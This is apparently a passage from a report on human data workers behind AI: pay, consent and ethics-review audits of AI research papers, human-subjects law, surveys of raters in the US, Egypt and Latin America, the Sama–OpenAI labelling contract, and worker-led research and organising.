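Philosophers can show from the meanings of the words, and from cases like the lost hiker, that consent and mutual gain don't guarantee fair terms. They can also show that payment doesn't turn pressure into free choice. But they need evidence to tell whether a particular rater has other offers, whether $4 covers rent in a particular town, or whether a higher rate would lead a developer to hire fewer people. Applying Steiner's theory requires a fact that is even harder to establish, the wage people would earn if an injustice had not happened.

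*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) includes a survey of 81 data workers, who objected to exploitative conditions rather than to data work itself. This supports the cautious reading of the non-worseness claim, on which critics should seek to improve these jobs rather than abolish them, though 81 workers can't represent a whole continent.

The $60 is harder to find out. A rater cannot see it, and the developer has good reason to keep it private. Even the developer may not know it, because each rating is one of many thousands and its effect on a model's later sales is very hard to isolate.

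## Audits of published research: ethics review, consent and payment

A developer can keep the value of a rating private, but researchers who publish usually describe how they worked with people, so an auditor can count how many mention ethics review, consent or payment.

In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, made such a count for two of the largest AI conferences, using a language model to analyse 9,556 papers from NeurIPS 2021–2022 and AAAI 2021–2023. A program split each paper into passages of 1,000 characters. The model classified each passage by whether the researchers collected data from people, whether the data were new, and whether people took part or were only the topic. It then combined these results to classify the whole paper. It identified 838 papers (8.8%) in which people had taken part, and checked those for reports of independent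 ethics review, informed consent and payment.

Two other audits cover earlier and later years. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, looked at papers that used crowdworkers and were published at three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL). Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, checked papers from IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation. This is a separate field from AI, but its researchers also test software on people.

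| Papers with participants | Reported payment | Reported ethics review | Reported consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, 2015–2020 (703 papers) | 17% | 2% | Not counted |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 43.8% |
| AAAI, 2021–2023 | 19.5% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| IEEE VIS, 2024–2025 (189 papers) | Not counted | 13.8% (together with consent) | 13.8% (together with review) |

The NeurIPS and AAAI figures are dated and rough. McKee calls the analysis exploratory. Spot checks removed a few papers that the model had wrongly included, but McKee does not report an error rate measured against human-coded papers. Besançon and Isenberg's experience suggests that errors are common. They coded the papers themselves and compared their answers with ChatGPT's. In the 25 complete disagreements over the 2025 papers, the human coder was right 14 times and ChatGPT 11 times.

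Still, only a large number of errors could produce the gap between NeurIPS and AAAI. NeurIPS had introduced an ethics and reproducibility checklist for authors in 2021, so part of the gap may come from what the conference asked authors to report rather than how they treated participants. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) found that psychologists who used crowdworkers frequently disclosed ethics reviews and payment, while authors at leading AI venues did so far less often despite similar guidance.

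The largest recent audit is *Who Annotates in NLP?*, by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), which covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. They used a language model to code the tasks and tested it against 72 tasks that people had coded. The model matched the agreed answers about as often as two people matched each other. Authors reported how they recruited participants for 90.4% of tasks but gave information on participant training for only 18.7%, and they often left out pay. Studies that asked people to judge a model's output omitted more of this information than studies that built datasets, which is discouraging for community-based evaluation. The audit did not cover consent or ethics review.

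### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences now ask authors about ethics review, consent and payment, but mostly require them only to answer the questions, not to adopt safeguards. According to the current NeurIPS checklist, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reproduces, the conference's code of ethics says workers should get at least the minimum wage "in the country of the data collector". If that means the researcher's country, the rule would help raters in poorer countries.

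Another checklist question is whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether a review board approved the work. Authors can answer "yes" without having had a review. *MemArena* (2026), which tests AI systems that manage personal memories, answered "yes" and then explained that the researchers had sought no review and that their three annotators were unpaid. The answer is arguably correct, since the paper does describe the situation, but anyone counting "yes" answers would overestimate how much review takes place. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) answered "N/A" on the grounds that its human annotation was "innocuous", but the checklist reserves that answer for papers with no crowdsourcing or human subjects.

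The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has used its own checklist since 2022. The ACL asks authors for the full instructions they gave participants, including any warnings about risks. It also asks how they recruited and paid participants, whether the pay was adequate for where participants live, how they obtained consent, and whether an ethics board approved the work or declared it exempt. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting when the ACL introduced the checklist. Reporting was already improving and then improved more slowly, though they can't say what would have happened without the checklist.

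In 2025 EMNLP, one of the association's conferences, published the completed checklists. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 3,214 of them. For main-conference papers, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than ten words. This figure covers every topic on the checklist, and a short explanation can be a good one. Jinnath and Zhao also found far fewer "yes" answers to the questions about participants than to the others. But many language-technology papers involve no participants, so this doesn't show how many authors neglected their participants.

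IEEE, the engineering society that publishes the visualisation papers, has a stricter rule. Authors must name the board that oversaw their research or explain why none did, and must report consent or explain why there was none. Besançon and Isenberg checked 255 papers and judged that 163 broke this rule, including some of their own. The organisers of IEEE VR 2026, a virtual-reality conference, announced that they would reject papers that lacked an ethics statement without sending them to peer review. In practice, they were lenient in doubtful cases and trusted authors to describe their local rules accurately.

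### Why a missing report does not prove a missing safeguard

Besançon learned this from complaints about his own papers. After he investigated research by a French medical institute during the pandemic, critics asked publishers and universities to investigate him. Some of his papers with Isenberg lacked the ethics statements that the publishers required. The investigations cleared them. Besançon's institution at the time did not require approval for that kind of study, and in other cases he had followed the proper procedures without mentioning them.

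Authors also report safeguards badly. Besançon and Isenberg found one paper whose ethics statement appeared only inside a figure, and at least two published papers whose authors had forgotten to replace "[Redacted]" with their university's name. Some authors wrote that participants gave consent "under our IRB protocol" (IRB is the American term for an ethics review board), which does not make clear whether a board had approved that particular study.

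AAAI's 2.6% is therefore probably well below the share of researchers who asked for consent, though it does show how little readers of AAAI papers could check. Audits can also overstate ethics review, because a reported approval doesn't prove that a board properly reviewed the study. In the French case, Besançon and colleagues found the same approval number in 248 papers, which covered different countries and groups of people.

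It is also unclear how much ethics review achieves. Besançon and Isenberg think it rarely changes a study's design in their low-risk field, but a board once made them run a study of graphic images in a supervised room instead of online.

### Human subject or research staff?

Some researchers don't mention a review because they believe the law required none. In the United States this depends on the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. It binds institutions that take federal research money or have agreed to follow it, and almost all US universities apply it to all their research on people. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, go through its definition. For a rater, it comes down to four questions:

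1. Is the project research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge"?
2. Do the researchers obtain information by intervening in the rater's life or interacting with the rater? Sending someone a task online counts as interaction.
3. Do they use, study or analyse that information?
4. Is the information *about* the rater?

If every answer is yes, the rater is a human subject. Researchers who obtain or use identifiable private information about living people also have human subjects, even if they never interact with them. In both cases, the researchers must go to a review board. The board, not the researchers, can declare a study exempt, for example if it involves a harmless task, consenting adults and anonymous answers.

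The fourth question causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a university team asks 200 Kikuyu speakers to score 50 chatbot answers for politeness, averages the scores and finds that one model is more polite than another. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the raters have worked as extra research staff and are not human subjects, because the finding is about the models rather than the people who supplied the scores.

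A month later the team goes back to the same scores and compares raters under 30 with raters over 60. It finds that the older group is much stricter about how a chatbot should address an elder. This finding is about the raters, so they are now human subjects. Their task and pay have not changed, and they may have finished the work before anybody thought of comparing age groups.

Kaushik and colleagues defend their reading by comparing crowdworkers with researchers, who often label small datasets themselves. They argue that if a crowdworker does the same task, the law should classify both people the same way, as staff or as subjects. A researcher who labels sentences is plainly not experimenting on themselves. And if providing useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every lab member would be a subject in the lab's own research, which is absurd.

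The argument is convincing for marking the verbs in a sentence but much weaker for community-based evaluation, where organisers recruit people because the research team can't do the task. A researcher who doesn't speak Kikuyu can't stand in for the rater, and a judgement of politeness depends partly on the person judging. Shmueli and colleagues point out that labelling hate speech can reveal a worker's politics, and cite University of Washington guidance that asking people what they think about something usually yields information about the people themselves. On that view, the Kikuyu speakers were human subjects from the start.

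Shmueli and colleagues also argue that a worker's ID number on a crowdwork platform is identifiable private information, because it is linked to an account with the worker's name and bank details. Researchers who store these numbers would therefore need at least an initial ethics review, even for routine tasks.

Ethics boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Whittier College's board says that interviews about things or products may not count, while Loyola University's board includes almost any published research that involves interaction with people. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board confirmed that building language datasets with crowdworkers, including experiments on how best to collect the data, is exempt from its oversight. Such experiments clearly involve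 human subjects by Kaushik and colleagues' analysis, since they measure how workers perform under different conditions. Research with human subjects can still be exempt, but the board has to grant the exemption.

### A loophole

The distinction between "from" and "about" also lets researchers avoid review without changing anything for participants. The team with the Kikuyu ratings could publish them without names and let another team compare the age groups. The first team would have analysed only the models, and the second would not have met the raters or used identifiable information. Both teams might therefore avoid review, although a single team that did both parts would need it.

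This has happened with real data, though Kaushik and colleagues don't suggest that anyone was trying to evade the rules. Several groups released datasets written by crowdworkers, with anonymous codes in place of the workers' names. Another group later used these datasets to study the workers, training models to predict which worker had written a given text. Anonymous codes protect workers from some later uses of their data, but they don't affect how the original researchers treated the workers while collecting it, which an ethics board may never have reviewed.

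Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule, so that a team would need approval before collecting data if it planned to publish a dataset that others could use to study the workers. This change wouldn't stop a team from splitting its own project into two applications and keeping the data private. For that case, they suggest that boards review a series of related studies together. They admit this would be difficult because machine-learning researchers often choose their questions only after seeing the data.

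They don't want the law to treat every crowdworker as a human subject. Where the research isn't about the workers, they would rely on employment law and workplace safety rules. That leaves a gap in protection for volunteers, who may have no employer, and the gap may include some of the riskiest work. In one study they discuss, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Those workers may not have been human subjects, because the researchers wanted to learn about the chatbot.

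### Why fair pay is not enough

Raters can be harmed whatever their legal classification. Shmueli and colleagues argue that paying at least the minimum wage does not settle the ethical questions, though they found the opposite view widespread among language researchers. The papers they audited gave little attention even to pay. Many reported the cost of each label or of the whole dataset, which does not show how much a worker earned per hour.

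Shmueli and colleagues list several harms that higher pay would not remove. Disturbing material can distress workers who read it. As early as 2000, people annotating broadcast news for a US data consortium reported nightmares about the task, and the consortium arranged activities to relieve their stress. Workers can also reveal more about themselves than they intend. Shmueli and colleagues rate this risk as low for factual labelling, medium for evaluation and high for writing tasks.

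Workers' privacy can fail in ways that researchers don't expect. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, a worker's ID also identified their Amazon account, so searching for it online could turn up their product reviews and eventually their name. One research group printed such IDs in a figure ranking its workers. Platforms also make it hard to know whether a worker is a child or belongs to another group that needs extra protection. The last risk listed, that points and daily goals could make the work addictive, is more speculative.

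The list describes possible problems but doesn't measure how often they occur. It is useful because each problem needs a remedy other than money, such as a warning, a substitute for the ID or a right to stop. Shmueli and colleagues want researchers to weigh these risks whether or not the law requires a review. They don't recommend sending every task to a review board, because they worry that slow boards would put university researchers at a disadvantage to companies.

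### McKee's principles and guidelines

McKee avoids the puzzle about "from" and "about" by redefining participants as living people who "provide or contribute information to researchers", particularly in systematic research. The Kikuyu speakers would count in both analyses, and so would volunteers. McKee doesn't explain how to exclude research staff, who also contribute information, but including too many people does little harm when the definition is used to decide whom to treat well.

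McKee proposes four principles. Autonomy, beneficence and justice come from the Belmont Report, where the first is called "respect for persons". For McKee, autonomy includes letting people decide whether they want to help build AI at all, which they can't do if researchers hide the purpose of a task. The fourth is accountability, a duty to explain the research and answer for its consequences to participants, colleagues and the public. McKee adds it because companies do so much AI research and have far more money, lawyers and information than the people they study.

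Before a study, researchers should submit their plan to an independent group that includes scientists, community representatives and someone who knows research ethics. Its members should be paid for their time and have no stake in the results. Researchers should also ask colleagues for criticism, since the group may not know how current models behave. They should deceive participants only with a strong justification and tell them the truth as soon as data collection ends.

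During the study, McKee's advice is more practical:

- Write consent forms in plain language, and state the point after which a participant can no longer withdraw their data.
- Keep risks close to those of everyday life, or justify them by specific benefits. Test a chatbot for harmful replies before participants talk to it.
- Pay by the hour, preferably a local living wage, and add a bonus when a task overruns. Pay people who leave early for the time they have spent.
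- Stay available while the task is running, because participants often complain that nobody answers when something breaks.
- Ask at the end whether participants want to add anything.
- Take particular care when inviting a company's own employees, who may feel unable to refuse.

Afterwards, researchers should report which board reviewed the study and what it decided, whether participants consented and knew that the work concerned AI, how the researchers found them, how long the task took and how much they earned. Reporting both time and earnings would let readers calculate hourly pay, which they can't do from a cost per label alone.

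These guidelines would have prevented most of the harms that Shmueli and colleagues list. They don't give participants a say in what a study measures, but McKee suggests a future version might add "co-partnership", in which communities help set the research agenda.

### Companies outside the review system

Companies do much of this research, and the Common Rule covers little of it, which is the most serious objection to relying on review boards. A company that takes no federal money and hasn't agreed to follow the rule has no duty under it to consult a board. Companies can also argue that their work isn't "research" under the rule because it aims to improve a product rather than produce generalizable knowledge.

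McKee replies that research can have aims other than generalizing, such as understanding how a process works, and that AI companies often claim much broader goals than better products, such as benefiting humanity. This is a fair reason to hold the companies to the ethical standards of research, but it doesn't bring them under the law, which depends on a link to federal funding.

Some companies have set up their own review bodies, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019. These bodies may know the technology better than a university board does, but a committee of employees would struggle to meet McKee's own condition that reviewers have no financial interest in the outcome. A university partner does not guarantee a higher standard of consent either. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment that changed the emotional tone of users'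 news feeds. They counted acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

Confidentiality agreements make outside checks even harder. McKee warns that participants who sign one before testing a new model may be afraid to report a real danger, even if the contract allows it, because they don't understand the legal language or worry about losing their pay.

A company that submits a paper to NeurIPS has to fill in the same checklist as a university. If a company doesn't publish its red teaming results, no conference checklist applies, and its participants don't appear in any of these audits.

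## Surveys and testimony from paid raters and annotators

People who do red teaming or rating work can describe it even when a company publishes nothing about it. Most of them work for outsourcing firms or online platforms that sell their labour to AI developers. Their accounts come from surveys, interviews and, more recently, studies they run themselves.

### The Ghost Workers survey

The most detailed US source is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet, directly or through contractors. TechEquity campaigns on the economic effects of the tech industry. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through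 workers' networks. The respondents worked for 28 firms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22% had experienced homelessness because they couldn't afford to move or find housing. They also had complaints about how the work is organised:

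| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks | 66% |
| Pay for time when no tasks are available | 30% |
| No pay for training | 26% |
| No pay for tests to qualify for a job | 53% |
| A suspension at some point | 31% (88% of these without pay) |
| Somewhat or very unclear standards for staying in good standing | 86% |

Platforms often suspend workers without a clear explanation. A former worker for Outlier, a Scale AI platform, logged in to find a notice that they had broken community guidelines. The support team sent what looked like a template reply. Three months later a manager restored the account, and the worker concluded that an automatic flag had caused the suspension. Another interviewee knew someone who lost access to nearly $1,000 of earnings and got the account back two years later.

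Quality scores can be just as hard to challenge. Someone with no business background marked down an answer by a business specialist at Outlier, and managers suggested that the specialist do more tasks to raise the average rather than appeal. GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy from a worker in Texas whose guidelines didn't cover many of the answers to be rated. Another GlobalLogic rater, Andrew Lauzon, said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own chatbot, when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. When raters do this, a developer that wants human judgement may be paying for its own model's output.

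Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for workers to complain or leave. One worker said the agreements weaken a résumé because applicants can't describe their past work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity withheld most workers' names to protect them from retaliation.

### Effective hourly pay

The $15 rate covers only paid hours. A worker with the median rate and hours earns $435 a week (29 × $15). If the worker also spends three unpaid hours waiting, the $435 is for 32 hours, or $13.59 an hour. With eight unpaid hours of waiting, the hourly rate falls to $11.76, and adding an unpaid two-hour qualification test that week lowers it to $11.15.

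All of these are above the federal minimum wage of $7.25, but many states set a higher minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. If waiting counts as work, someone paid $14 an hour for 29 hours a week would average less than that minimum after about half an hour of unpaid waiting each week.

Time limits can cut pay more sharply. A Telus worker said a task might allow five minutes to check a three-hour video, and that a rater who takes ten minutes still gets paid for five. At a nominal $14 an hour, that rater effectively earns $7. An Outlier worker on a red teaming project had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if every attempt failed, although the developer also learns something about the model from a failed attack.

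Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay. About 16 of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period, but people who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to do the calculation.

### What a union's survey can show

AWU-CWA had a stake in the survey's results. In the report's press release, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union's president called on data workers to join its fight. A survey distributed through a union's networks reaches people with grievances more easily than people who are content, or who tried the work for a month and left, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all US data workers who wait without pay. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

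Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent. According to the summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they aren't trained for, but the detailed answers add up to 83%, including people who said it happens about once a month. The share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another. These inconsistencies don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

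The survey is better evidence that certain practices exist than of how common they are. When workers at several firms describe unexplained suspensions, one bad manager can't be the cause. Comparisons between groups in the sample are also more reliable than the totals, because the groups were recruited the same way. For example, 56% of contractors got no pay for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees, though the sample included only about 30 contractors. The companies hold complete pay records and could correct any exaggeration by publishing them.

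### Egypt and Latin America

For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) posted their questionnaire as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker in 2024 and received 639 complete responses. This method reaches workers with and without grievances, but it misses anyone the platforms have banned and probably over-represents people who take whatever task is on offer.

Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month. For 83% the main motive was financial need, and three-quarters depended on the platforms to pay their bills. Raymond and colleagues point out that the monthly figure is less than half of Egypt's minimum wage of about $147. But respondents spent only about 12 hours a week on platforms, and nearly half had another job. For a 40-hour week, the minimum wage is roughly 85 cents an hour, and Raymond and colleagues put the average Egyptian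 hourly rate at $1.01. Platform work therefore paid slightly more per hour than ordinary work in Egypt, but there was too little of it and earnings were erratic. This wage might well pass Wertheimer's competitive-price test, but it probably would not pass Sample's basic-needs test.

Some workers also have difficulty collecting their earnings. One worker said that Clickworker holds payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that the money reaches a bank card only at the start of the following month. 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their earnings into Egypt. In a focus group, another worker recalled that people who complained together about a rate cut were banned.

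In Latin America the evidence is mostly from interviews. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, mostly in Venezuela, and argues that AI companies' use of data work depends on existing inequalities within and between countries. Many Venezuelans took up the work while their economy was collapsing, so their situation is closer to that of Locke's hungry town, where the need is widely shared, than to that of his captain in distress.

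Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story, quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. That would be $3 to $15 an hour at one task a minute, or 60 cents to $3 at one task every five minutes. It also reports that Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, pays about one cent for some tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

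### Fairwork's platform ratings

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, checks claims like Scale AI's from outside. It gave 16 online platforms scores out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. Its researchers read the contracts, ask managers for evidence and survey workers. They award a point only when they find clear evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove bad treatment. Putting the burden of proof on the company is reasonable because it has the records.

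Remotasks scored 2 and received neither of the points for pay. Amazon Mechanical Turk and Microworkers scored 0, Clickworker and Upwork 1, and Appen 3. Prolific, which many academic researchers use to find participants, scored 5 but didn't get the point for paying most workers at least their local minimum wage. University teams that recruit raters through Prolific therefore have to set a fair rate themselves.

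ComeUp, Elharefa and Translated scored highest, with 8 each. In the previous round, Fairwork (2023) gave no platform more than 5. However, part of the improvement comes from changes to written terms. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 such changes, and Fairwork warns that somebody needs to check whether workers benefit. Clickworker earned its only point for paying people on time and in full, which is hard to reconcile with the 39-day wait in Egypt.

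Fairwork also surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, mostly recruiting them on the platforms and paying them at least the UK minimum wage for their time. About 31% had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment. More than half of the platforms had an appeal process, but 40% of the workers didn't know of one. Fairwork says the sample isn't representative. Even so, the US and Egyptian studies also report non-payment and opaque decisions, and all three teams recruited respondents differently.

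### Lawyers at $400 an hour

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering some experts far higher pay in October 2026 to help train AI models. Civil rights lawyers could get up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170, and software engineers up to $120.

| Work | Hourly pay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
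| Platform tasks in Egypt (Raymond and colleagues) | $1.22 | Average among survey respondents |
| US data work (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) | $15 | Median for paid hours |
| Expert tasks on Outlier (Dawn) | $30–50 | Rates in job listings |
| Legal expertise (PYMNTS) | Up to $400 | Recruiters' top offer |

The last two figures are offers, which don't show how many hours anyone gets. A lawyer who spent ten unpaid hours on applications and tests and then got two hours of work would earn $800 for 12 hours, or about $67 an hour. That is still good pay, but the work is just as insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes highly qualified trainers on $150 an hour or more as easily replaced. Hendrix's *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026) summarizes Posada's view that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. In the Ghost Workers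 interviews, a worker with a PhD said the company had recruited biology experts and then given them the same tasks as everybody else.

These offers show that developers will pay a lot for judgement they can't get more cheaply. They also show that pay depends on a rater's other options. A civil rights lawyer has paying clients, so a recruiter has to compete with them. The Xichangana speakers who judged stories about diabetes had knowledge that is probably rarer among AI developers than legal knowledge, but they received an internet allowance and gift vouchers. Their case shows that scarce knowledge doesn't earn high pay by itself, though it doesn't prove that their judgement was worth $400 an hour to anyone.

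### Flexibility and income

Many workers in these low-paid jobs want to keep them. Respondents to the Ghost Workers survey valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many would stay if pay and conditions improved. Of the respondents, 34% had a disability. One contractor on Google projects had returned to online work after catching Covid three times in a campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. An internet safety evaluator in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or napped because the family couldn't afford childcare. This part of the report is especially credible because it comes from a union, which has little reason to exaggerate how much people like such jobs.

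Workers elsewhere have similar reasons. Egyptian respondents also liked working from home, though money mattered more to them. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey of more than 5,000 data workers, many of them highly educated people who had trouble getting ordinary jobs, such as migrants and people caring for relatives.

Any judgement about fair pay should count the flexibility these jobs offer. But flexibility also makes a low wage easier to impose, because someone who can only work from home has fewer alternatives after a pay cut. It is also worth less when tasks arrive unpredictably. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when good jobs appeared. A worker on Mindrift, another platform, told the Pulitzer Center that people raced to post elephant emojis under an announcement to get a place on a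 project called Elephant.

Some workers also worry that they would lose their jobs if the legal minimum wage rose. Gill expected Telus to let him go when Missouri's minimum rose to $15, because he thought the company wouldn't pay it. He is only one worker, but the job loss he predicted is the danger described in Faraci's "reasonable view."

### Sama and OpenAI

The best-known pay figures in the industry come from a contract that ended before ChatGPT was released. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, had hired Kenyans from late 2021 to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter. The work distressed some of the labellers. According to Perrigo, they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour.

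Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the pay of team leaders and quality checkers. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* gives a similar figure, under $2 an hour, for data workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

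These contracts give a rare view of both what OpenAI paid and what workers received. Workers received about 11% of OpenAI's price by Perrigo's lowest figure and about 30% by Sama's highest. OpenAI presumably expected an hour of labelling to be worth at least the $12.50 it paid. The replies show how outsourcing divides responsibility, since OpenAI could say that Sama was responsible for pay, while Sama could say that its own costs used up much of the money.

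### The Data Workers' Inquiry

In the short documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge tells how conditions at Sama in Nairobi led to the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The film is part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces. The idea goes back to 1880, when Karl Marx wrote a questionnaire for French workers. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* says the questionnaire had 100 questions about the practical details of their jobs.

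Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, explain how the modern version works. Between 2023 and 2025 the organisers, most of them researchers in Germany or at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), worked with 25 data workers from ten countries:

1. The organisers chose data workers who were already involved in organising their colleagues, since such people would know the risks and have support. They hired each for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at €35 an hour, which is what an entry-level researcher earns at a German university.
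2. Each worker or group chose a question and got training in research methods, an adviser and a budget. They interviewed or surveyed colleagues, and could pay them from the budget.
3. They chose how to present the results, and produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts, films and written reports. Local lawyers checked each work before publication.
4. The workers kept authorship and ownership. The organisers published the works under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, so that workers wouldn't have to keep repeating painful stories to journalists.

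Three content moderators at Telus in Germany, for example, adapted Marx's questions and recorded a podcast with their colleagues. They had signed strict non-disclosure agreements but decided to name both Telus and its client, Meta. The organisers used pseudonyms and distorted the moderators' voices to protect them. The moderators spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. Miceli later read a letter with their demands at a hearing of the European Parliament.

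### Does the Inquiry avoid extraction?

Participation is extractive when a community contributes knowledge or labour and gets little benefit or control in return. The Inquiry does well by this standard. It paid workers between €1,750 and €2,450 for a full engagement, and they decided what to ask and how to present their findings. Some people outside the project also benefited. While researching migrant women at Sama, Botlhokwa Ranta learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers couldn't afford to leave Nairobi. Ranta and the organisers helped set up a fund that paid for passports and tickets home for 11 women.

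But the organisers still controlled the money and decided who could join. Miceli and colleagues thank the 25 workers for a "decisive role" in shaping the method, but the paper's seven authors all come from the organising team, though one is also a data worker. Academic credit for the method therefore goes mainly to the organisers. The open licence spares workers more interviews but lets others build on their stories without paying them. Only the workers could lose their jobs if an employer recognised a voice.

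Miceli and colleagues raise many of these doubts themselves and ask how to ensure that "participation is not a euphemism for exploitation". They also admit that one worker supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which clashed with the project's Marxist roots. If workers are the experts on their own situation, organisers can't listen only to those who share their politics.

On balance, the design is less extractive for the 25 workers than any of the surveys above is for its respondents. It gives the workers roughly what Arnstein called partnership. It can't do the same for the other people whose conditions they describe, because telling the public about an employer doesn't oblige the employer to change.

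Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* can uncover things that a questionnaire would miss. It reports, for example, that Kenyan firms deliberately recruited people from slums, and that some migrants in Germany had residence permits tied to their contracts. But the Inquiry selects workers who already organise, which makes sense for their safety, so contented workers hardly appear. The same few people also appear in several sources. Fuentes, whom AFP interviewed about her pay, also made an animated film for the Inquiry and testified at the European Parliament, so these three accounts are one person's testimony.

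### Workers' organisations

Several of these workers now run their own organisations. According to Dawn, the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members in October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, also wrote a testimony for the Inquiry.

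The clearest gains so far have come where workers share an employer or a large client. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say the union's support helped win a 2023 pay rise that took some Google search raters from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. In 2024, Accenture workers assigned to Google's help pages won a contract with six weeks' severance pay and a ban on keystroke-tracking software.

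Platform workers find it harder to organise, because they rarely meet and a platform can close their accounts. Some still build their own networks. An Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues about starting a worldwide Facebook group for people on one platform and now running about 20 groups. Fairwork gave six of the 16 platforms it rated a point for workers' freedom to organise, but found none that bargains with a workers' body.

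Data Workers United, which held its first event online in late November 2026, aims to connect such groups across countries. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people attended. One attendee asked how to organise where no community exists yet, which is harder when contracts forbid people to talk about their work. A Venezuelan worker advised starting to talk to others and collect information.

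Data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the US are behind the initiative, together with DAIR and the Berlin organisation Superrr. Over the next two years they want to offer training, help workers organise labour disputes and possibly hold a world congress in autumn 2027. For now the initiative depends on money from a philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam.

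## Psychological harm: interviews, surveys and experiments on protection

Some of the Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI found it distressing, and better pay would not have changed what they had to read. Most of what psychologists know about this kind of harm comes from studying content moderators, who review posts, pictures and videos that may break a platform's rules. They know much less about people who rate AI output or try to provoke harmful responses. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that even for moderators, only a few recent studies have tried to measure or improve wellbeing, and there is little agreement on what to measure. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

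### How the work can injure people

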